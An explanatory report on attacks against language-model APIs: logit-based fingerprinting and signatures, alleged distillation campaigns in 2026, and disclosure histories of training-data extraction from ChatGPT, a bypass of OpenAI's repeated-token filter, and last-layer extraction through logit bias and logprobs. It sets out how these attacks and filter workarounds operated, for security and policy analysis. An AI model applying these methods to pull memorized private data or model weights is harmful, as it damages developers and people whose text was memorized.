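Unlike Carlini's team, Finlayson and colleagues recommended that companies consider leaving the weakness open. They argued that customers of a closed model have no other good way to find out whether the company has changed it.

All of a model's outputs lie in a subspace that depends on its last layer, and two different models almost never have the same subspace. The earlier example of a tiny model with tokens A to D shows how a customer could use this. In that model, the logits of C and D always add up to twice the logit of A. The same rule holds for logprobs, because the shared constant adds the same amount to both sides.

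Suppose a customer gets the logits 1, 3, 4 and −2 for a prompt, and a week later gets 2, 1, 3 and 1 for the same prompt. In both sets, the third and fourth logits add up to twice the first, so the last layer is probably the same, and the company may have changed a hidden instruction. If the second set is instead 1, 3, 4.5 and −2, the third and fourth logits add up to 2.5 rather than 2, so the company has changed the last layer. The table gives the general version.

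| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| Different logits, same subspace | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Subspace altered in only a few directions | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that makes a restricted change to the weights |
| Different subspace | Full fine-tuning |

The researchers tested the basic idea on the 70-million-weight Pythia model, using snapshots its developers had published from throughout its training. An output from one snapshot fit that snapshot's subspace but not the subspaces of the snapshots just before and after it, or those of other similar models. They did not test the LoRA row and left the method for detecting such changes to future work.

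The same check could expose a company that breaches an open model's license by selling the model as its own. A hidden instruction might change the model's answers about its identity, but it would not change the last layer. The company could fine-tune the model slightly first, so a match is strong evidence of copying, but a mismatch doesn't rule it out.

The researchers estimate that mapping the subspace of a model like GPT-3.5 would cost about $500 if the API always gave the same answer to the same query, and about $2,700 if it drew on four slightly different copies of the model. Customers could share the map until the company next changed the model's last layer.

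A more basic obstacle is that many APIs no longer return the logprobs the check needs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many companies' models. Of the 710 model endpoints that answered a test query, 164 (23 percent) returned logprobs. Most gave 20 per token, while xAI gave eight and Microsoft's Azure gave five. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs. That seems slightly too strong, since xAI also returned them, but customers of most commercial models could not run the check.

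Customers may also want to know a model's numerical precision, since companies can save money by using shorter numbers. The one-query test by Zhang and colleagues, which distinguished 32-bit from 16-bit logits in OpenAI's models, can also recognize 8-bit ones. A customer could notice from a single reply that a host had quietly switched to a cheaper format, if the change affected the format of the logits and not just the weights.

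### Signatures that are hard to forge

Anyone who has mapped a model's subspace can invent logprobs that fit it. A user could therefore fake a harmful reply and blame the company, and checking the reply's logprobs against the subspace would not show whether the model produced it.

In 2025 Finlayson and colleagues proposed a better signature, the ellipsoid that the last layer makes by stretching the sphere of normalized hidden vectors. Anyone with the last layer's weights can check an output by reversing the stretching and seeing whether the result has the expected length. The researchers compared outputs from four open models, first adjusting each output to fit the other models' subspaces. Each output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test could also distinguish the final version of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 from the last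 snapshot before it.

A forger would have to find the ellipsoid from the outputs, which costs far more than finding the subspace. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a hidden dimension of 4,650. For a model of 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they would cost more than $16 million. The forger would then have to fit the ellipsoid to the data. Extrapolating from tests with up to 256 dimensions, the researchers estimate that this would take thousands of years for a typical model of that size, though they advise against relying on the exact figure.

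One proposal is that the law could require companies to give their models' ellipsoids to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether a model had produced a given reply. But the scheme authenticates the scores for only one token at a time, so a forger could combine genuine outputs from separate queries into a reply that the model never wrote. It also requires logprobs, and nobody has proved that the known methods are the fastest way to forge them.

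*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes using the order in which a model ranks tokens as its signature instead. Forging this signature belongs to a class of problems that mathematicians believe are intractable in general, whereas forging an ellipsoid is possible but very expensive with the known method. But any change to the weights completely changes the ranking signature. A customer can therefore use it to detect updates, but a company can't rely on it to trace a stolen model, since the thief could remove it with a little more training.

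None of these signatures would show that a rival had trained its own model on the replies of another company's model, because the rival's model has its own last layer and therefore its own subspace, ellipsoid and rankings.

### Copying what a model does

Exact weight recovery aims for fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones, while copying a model's behaviour aims only for accuracy, meaning that the copy performs a task equally well. If an original and its copy each answer 90 of 100 exam questions correctly but miss different questions, the copy matches the original's accuracy, but its fidelity is poor because the two disagree on 20 questions. Accuracy is enough for a thief who wants to sell a competing product, but fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the original, for example to find inputs that make it misbehave.

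Distillation aims at accuracy. The developer saves the stronger model's replies to many prompts and trains a weaker model to assign them high probability. Logprobs would help, because they give the stronger model's probabilities for alternatives to each token, but text alone is enough. Distillation therefore works with any API or chat product that returns useful answers, while the attack on the last layer needs an unusual combination of settings.

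The stronger model can also write out its reasoning step by step, which gives the weaker model examples of how to reach an answer. Or it can grade the weaker model's attempts, and the developer can use those grades to train the weaker model by reinforcement learning.

### What the companies alleged in 2026

In February 2026 the three largest American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes the conduct of Anthropic's own competitors. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleged that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway. The table gives Anthropic's figures.

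| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to copy, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool and computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic wrote that it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from IP addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests. It also said it had traced some of the requests to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the records belong to Anthropic. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the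 three companies had responded publicly.

OpenAI made its accusation in a letter of 12 February to a US House committee on competition with China. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies. It also described a shift from collecting models' reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine machine-written training data with large-scale cleaning and reinforcement learning. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Google made a similar allegation the same month.

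The alleged numbers then grew. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in a June letter that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a news report, puts one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges, though it isn't clear whether this includes the 28.8 million.

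The US government took the companies' side. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six China-based companies and called distillation the core of their AI development strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory also disputes the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training a model, because the figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. China responded by threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

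These allegations are more about broken contracts than about distillation itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic alleged violations of corporate law, but Anthropic's post cites its terms of service and regional restrictions. The post also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Computer Weekly points out that the companies complaining are widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. Both disputes are about training a model on somebody's text against their wishes, so a company that defends its own training on copyrighted books will find it awkward to object to distillation. One difference is that the American companies have a contract with their customers, but had none with the novelists whose books were pirated.

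### Which loss is larger

Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation does. Distillation looks like a much greater threat than the attack they demonstrated. Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries, slightly more than the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint. It produced about 51 million numbers, which can't be used to generate text without the rest of the model. If Anthropic is right, the exchanges with Claude produced millions of worked examples of coding and reasoning that a competitor could train on immediately.

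A company can also stop the last-layer attack by changing its API, and the stolen weights lose most of their value when it replaces the model. But the company can't stop selling answers, and a competitor keeps whatever its model has learned from them. The competitor may not need an account, since Chinese companies have allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers.

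How much distillation contributes to the accused companies' models is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. The government advisory refers to billions of tokens, while the two web collections that Liu and colleagues searched contained about 8 trillion. Even 10 billion tokens would be only about 0.1 percent of that, so a company would still have to pre-train its own model. But carefully chosen answers may improve a model far more per token than web pages do, especially late in training. The clearest way to measure the effect would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, which the accused companies are best placed to do.

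Just Security, a law and policy publication, concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the gains came from distillation. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, because it argues that the distillation campaigns show the need for American limits on chip exports to China.

OpenAI considered the size of GPT-3.5 sensitive enough to ask Carlini and colleagues not to publish it. A competitor could use a model's size to estimate what the model costs to run, and so how far the company could cut prices. Customers would also benefit from knowing the size, particularly if a company replaced a model with a smaller one under the same name. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the size doesn't help anyone reproduce the weights or improve a rival model, and that the gain in trust outweighs the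 harm.

Their argument is weaker for their other results. They admit that their shortcut for collecting complete outputs also helps people copy a model or reconstruct its hidden prompts, but reply that both threats were already known. Cutting the number of queries per output from 25,000 to 800 could still make a known threat practical.

Exposing logprobs can also harm people other than the developer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's 20 highest logits contain information about its input that nobody had asked the model for. Simple classifiers trained on as few as 100 examples predicted such details better than chance. A product that showed these logits to third parties could therefore reveal something about a user's private input that the reply never mentioned.

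Fighting distillation may also make models harder to audit. The American agencies recommend that companies secretly send suspected distillers to weaker models or alter their answers. A company that did this to a customer it wrongly suspected would be making the kind of hidden change that Finlayson and colleagues wanted customers to be able to detect.

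## How OpenAI and Google responded

The researchers who found these leaks mostly followed responsible disclosure, a software security convention in which whoever finds a flaw reports it to the affected company and waits, usually 90 days, before publishing. The table gives the dates for the production models.

| Finding | Reported | Change that followed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leaks text after repeating a word | 30 August 2023 | Filter on repeated single tokens, around the time of publication | 28 November 2023 |
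| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leak text after longer repeated strings | 24 January 2024 | Wider filter, by 29 January 2024 | 19 March 2024 |
| OpenAI's and Google's APIs reveal the last layer | December 2023 | Google's around the end of February 2024, OpenAI's on 3 March | March 2024 |
| Four companies' models reproduce books | 9 September 2025 | None reported | January 2026 |

### OpenAI's help with GPT-2

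GPT-2 is missing from the table because anyone could already download its weights, so OpenAI had nothing to switch off. Carlini and colleagues sent all 1,800 of their candidates to OpenAI, which checked them against GPT-2's training data, so the researchers never handled the dataset themselves.

OpenAI's search broke each candidate into small overlapping pieces and looked for places in the training data where all the pieces occurred close together. This allowed for differences in how the text was split into tokens, but it could also accept a passage that only resembled the candidate. The researchers' web searches had required an exact match, so the two checks together are much stronger than OpenAI's alone. OpenAI also counted how often particular strings occurred in the data, which no outsider could have done.

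The researchers masked personal details in the paper and got permission from the person whose contact information they used as their main example. They reported their findings to OpenAI but could not contact everyone who was training large models, and hoped that publication would alert the rest. They also found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had released to demonstrate GPT-3.

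### ChatGPT's filter and the gap in it

Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while he was working on a different paper. On 31 July, he and his colleagues compared the output with the Pile and recognized some of it as training text. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published exactly 90 days later. Other people had already posted about the behaviour in early August, but Nasr and his colleagues held back their discovery that some of the output was training text during those 90 days.

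OpenAI began refusing prompts that repeated a single token many times, but it's unclear whether it did so before the paper came out. The Dropbox engineers Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that the filter followed publication and in another that it already existed by then. The earliest blocked request they show is from 4 January 2024.

ChatGPT users saw a warning instead. In early December 2023, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service and content policy. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* describes a similar test in which ChatGPT warned that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service" and leaked nothing.

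Neowin's reporter then read the terms and found no rule against asking for repeated words. OpenAI did forbid "any automated or programmatic method to extract data or output", giving scraping and harvesting as examples, except as permitted through the API. Typing a single request by hand isn't an automated method, and a researcher sending thousands through the API could point to the exception. The warning also mentioned the content policy, so OpenAI may have had a different rule in mind, but it declined to tell Neowin whether the behaviour was against its policies. 404 Media's headline called the request a violation outright, which the terms did not.

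In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found a gap in the filter while reviewing the security of Dropbox's products, some of which run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI was blocking repeats of single tokens, but repeats of some longer strings still made the models diverge and leak training data. The engineers reported this on 24 January. OpenAI asked them to wait 90 days before publishing, soon confirmed the problem, and was blocking the longer strings by 29 January. It then let them publish about five weeks early.

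Their evidence of leaking is good but less clear-cut than they suggest. They describe more than 100 matching tokens in a row from a software manual, but by their own count the match consists of four separate runs. The longest has 43 tokens, so none would meet the 50-token standard. Four long runs from one web page are still very hard to explain by chance. Their GPT-4 example was a passage from the Bible, which will have appeared many times in the model's training data.

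Researchers reported that some requests for endless repetition made GPT-4 run for more than ten minutes, which an attacker could exploit to waste computing power. OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug, but it started cutting off such requests.

### Closing the cheap route to the last layer

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack on the last layer in November 2023. In December they notified every company they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case somebody found a variant that worked on those too. They write that Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Ninety days before 3 March is 4 December, so they must have sent the notices in the first days of December and Google must have acted around the end of February.

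Both companies restricted the combined use of logit bias and logprobs. OpenAI still let customers send both settings, but the bias no longer affected the returned logprobs. In the earlier example with "mat", "sofa" and "moon", where the API shows only the top two logprobs, a bias of 3 used to make "moon" appear. After the change, the bias still makes the model choose "moon" about two thirds of the time, but the API lists "mat" at −0.41 and "sofa" at −1.41 whatever bias the customer sets, so the logit for "moon" stays hidden.

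Some customers found out about the change when their software stopped working. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer explains that they had been adding 100 to the logits of a few tokens so that the returned logprobs would cover only those tokens. This is useful for a shop that sorts reviews into "good" and "bad", for example, and needs only the probability of each label.

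A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the same change to about 4 March and adds that the API had started returning 20 logprobs per token instead of five, which makes up for some of the loss. If both labels are among the top 20, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the shop can divide each by their sum to get 75 and 25 percent. It can't do this if either label ranks below 20th.

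The larger number of logprobs also creates a risk, because the test of a model's number format and the guesses about private inputs in *What do your logits know?* both work with the top 20. Google and OpenAI closed one leak, but OpenAI may have widened another, smaller one at about the same time.

### How much the change raised the price

Carlini and colleagues say the change makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible, since a slower version needs only logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the possible outputs of a model like GPT-3.5 would cost about $16,000 without logprobs, 32 times the cost of about $500 with them. The two teams assume different methods for the case without logprobs, which probably explains much of the difference between their estimates.

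Finlayson and colleagues point out a weakness in relying on price: only one customer has to pay to map the model's outputs, and that customer could share the map with everyone else. They estimate that, with the map, their shortcut would cut the queries needed to collect each complete output from 800,000 to roughly 33,000.

Closing the route also left customers with whatever they had already collected. Finlayson and colleagues gathered their outputs from GPT-3.5 in February 2024, when OpenAI knew of the problem but had not yet acted. According to OpenAI's October 2026 API reference, the company plans to shut down that version on 23 October 2026. If OpenAI never altered the model's last layer, a map of that layer made in February 2024 would have stayed accurate for more than two and a half years.

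OpenAI still documents both logit bias and logprobs. Both settings appear in its May 2026 API reference, and in July it still had a help page on using logit bias. In the October reference, which covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that support for each setting varies by model. The slower attack may still work on models that accept logit bias, though nobody has demonstrated it on a live product.

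Anthropic was never exposed because it had never offered logit bias. Carlini and colleagues take this as evidence that small API design choices can decide whether an attack works. They don't say whether Anthropic left the setting out for security, so it is hard to credit the company with foresight. Anthropic's customers also never had the feature, which OpenAI's customers were complaining about losing.

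### What the other defences would have cost

The companies had alternatives. Carlini and colleagues list several in the paper, and each takes something from customers or from the company.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Customers can no longer steer or restrict the output this way |
| Offer only a list of banned tokens | Stops it, with a limit on the list | Customers can forbid words but not favor them |
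| Separate logit bias from logprobs | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't get probabilities for a chosen set of tokens |
| Add noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | Less accurate probabilities |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Stops it up to a chosen model size | The company must track everybody's queries |
| Detect suspicious customers | Uncertain | Monitoring, and false accusations |
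| Add fake dimensions to the last layer | Hides the true size | A little random noise in every answer |
| Redesign the last layer | Stops it | A much larger layer, or a new model |

Removing logit bias is the simplest defence and one of the strongest. Finlayson and colleagues agree that no known method would recover complete outputs without logit bias. But customers use the setting for legitimate work, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format or blocking unwanted words, and researchers use it to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

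A list of banned tokens would still let customers block tokens but not otherwise adjust their logits. Carlini and colleagues write that this would prevent their attack, but that seems to depend on how the API applies the bans and how many it allows. Suppose a customer bans "sofa" in the earlier example, and the API calculates its logprobs after the ban. The API would then list "mat" and "moon", exactly 2 apart, and reveal the hidden logit. A customer who could ban any number of tokens could repeat this through the whole vocabulary. With a limit of 300, the customer would see only about 300 logits per prompt, far too few to measure a model with thousands of dimensions.

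Khilar's test suggests that hiding the size would take enough noise to badly degrade the logprobs, although much less would protect the weights. Customers could also average the noise away by repeating queries, unless the company added the same noise every time.

A rate limit could block the attack, which needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model has dimensions. Each biased query reveals five logits, so for a model with 4,096 dimensions, a company could allow 819 biased queries per prompt, which would reveal 4,095 logits, one too few. But a limit based on the model's true size would reveal that size, so the company would have to pick another number. It would also have to record which prompts each customer had sent. Because one person can open many accounts, it would need to pool these records across all customers, which Carlini and colleagues warn creates a serious privacy risk.

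Detecting attackers avoids the need for a fixed limit. But other researchers have often defeated earlier detection systems, and an honest customer with unusual needs may look like an attacker.

The remaining defences change the model. After training, a company can add extra columns to the last layer and feed them random numbers small enough that they hardly affect the predictions. The researchers did this to GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and made it appear to have 1,024. This misleads a competitor about the model's size, but the enlarged layer still contains the true one.

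To eliminate the vulnerability, a developer could remove the narrow linear step on which the attack depends, for example by putting a nonlinear function before a final layer that is wider than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this layer would need more than 10 billion weights, about 24 times as many as an ordinary last layer with 4,096 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a less expensive design in which the model reads and writes bytes instead of tokens. Because there are only 256 possible bytes, fewer than the model's dimensions, its outputs would no longer be confined to a subspace that reveals information about the model. However, the company would have to train a new model.

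Given this list, OpenAI and Google's choice looks reasonable. They kept both settings but stopped customers from combining them, which few needed to do. This made the attack too expensive for most people who were only curious about a model's size, though a rich competitor could still afford it.

### Four companies and the books

The companies responded much less to the book experiments. On 9 September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they had extracted long passages of books and would publish after 90 days. Every company except xAI acknowledged the message. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The researchers don't name these systems or report any changes the companies made in response.

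Nothing connects Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product to the report, since companies routinely replace models. A newer model trained on the same books could also have memorized them.

The lack of visible change does not necessarily mean the companies were indifferent. OpenAI could block repeated tokens in days because they are easy to recognize, and a company can change an API setting without changing the model. Preventing the extraction of books is harder. Some of these products already had output filters, which the procedure got past, and stricter filters might block students who quote a novel in an essay. The companies may have been working on stricter filters in December, or may have thought the risk too small to justify them.

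### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

Security engineers distinguish between a vulnerability, a flaw in a system, and an exploit, a particular way of taking advantage of it. For example, a shop's website might show an invoice to anyone who types its number into the address bar, and a thief could write a program that tries every number from 1 to 100,000. The shop could block visitors who request more than 50 invoices an hour, which would stop this program but not a thief with many computers or a lot of patience. It could stop all of these thieves by checking that the person asking for an invoice is the customer it belongs to.

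OpenAI's filter on repeated tokens blocked one kind of prompt but did not fix ChatGPT's two underlying flaws, memorization and divergence. The Dropbox engineers soon got around the first version of the filter, and Nasr's team later bypassed it altogether by fine-tuning the model. The warnings about terms of service were a weaker defense, since they could discourage honest users but were unlikely to stop someone seeking private data.

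Yona and colleagues wrote a better patch for divergence in a LLaMA model, one that addresses its cause and not just the prompts that trigger it. The memorized text would still be in the model, though, and another method could extract it.

Developers have to address memorization during training. After the GPT-2 experiments, Carlini and colleagues recommended carefully removing duplicates from the training data, which reduces memorization but can't prevent all of it. They also recommended differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the model. It comes closest to a true fix, but it makes training slower and the model usually less accurate. The guarantee also depends on what the developer counts as a record. If the limit applies to single web pages, a phone number that appears on 30 pages gets much weaker protection than one that appears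 on only one. None of the researchers reports that a company changed its training because of their findings.

The change to OpenAI's API is harder to classify because it depends on what the flaw was. If the flaw was that customers could read hidden logits straight from the API, OpenAI fixed it, because customers can no longer use a bias to reveal hidden logprobs. The change is only a patch if the flaw was that a model's outputs reveal the shape of its last layer, since anyone who finds a cheap new way to learn logits can repeat the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the temperature setting, or a limit on how many top tokens the model may choose from, might provide one. The second description is the better guide to future risk, but the higher price of the attack was most of what mattered to customers and companies in 2024.

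Patches are often the right response. OpenAI widened its filter within five days, while training a new model to memorize less would have taken months and would not have helped people already using the old one. But a company or its customers may wrongly treat a blocked prompt as proof that the model no longer contains the text.

### Who gets permission

OpenAI gave unusual help to the researchers who attacked the last layer of its models. It approved the attempt in advance and confirmed the results. In return, at OpenAI's request, the researchers deleted all the data, ran the full attack only on the two oldest models, and did not publish the size of GPT-3.5.

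These terms protected OpenAI, and the company's confirmation made the results more credible. But the work is now nearly impossible to repeat because the data are gone, the API has changed, and the shutdown dates for all five models have passed. Researchers can still test the method on open models, but they must take the figures for ada on trust.

The researchers had closer ties to OpenAI and Google than most people do. Nine of the 14 worked at Google DeepMind, and one, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI helped write the code that disguises a model's size. Seven of the ten who had attacked ChatGPT the year before worked at Google DeepMind, and two of the 12 who extracted text from GPT-2 in 2020 worked at OpenAI.

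It is awkward that Google employees published the sizes of three OpenAI models but gave no figure for PaLM-2, their own company's model. They say that OpenAI's models were the only ones for which anybody could get advance permission, which implies that Google had not allowed an attack on PaLM-2. There's no sign that they favored their employer, whose API they named as vulnerable and helped to get changed.

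Researchers without such standing have still done important work. The four who extracted books, at Stanford and Yale, notified the companies and waited. Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, describe no arrangement with OpenAI. They found the same weakness on their own and published an estimate of the size that OpenAI had asked the larger team to withhold. Carlini and colleagues cite this independent discovery as a reason for publishing, since a malicious person could also find a flaw that two teams found at about the same time.

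Finlayson's team could not get confirmation that their estimate was right. A researcher who suspected that a model had leaked a private document would have the same problem.

An outsider also has to guess what is allowed. A student who read ChatGPT's warning in December 2023 would have found nothing in the terms about repeating words, and OpenAI would not explain. Someone who works at Google can probably get a reply, but a student might reasonably decide not to risk losing the account. Companies could reduce this imbalance with little effort by publishing rules for research on their models. The rules should cover which tests they permit, how to report a leak, and whether they will check a suspected passage against the training data, as OpenAI did for GPT-2.
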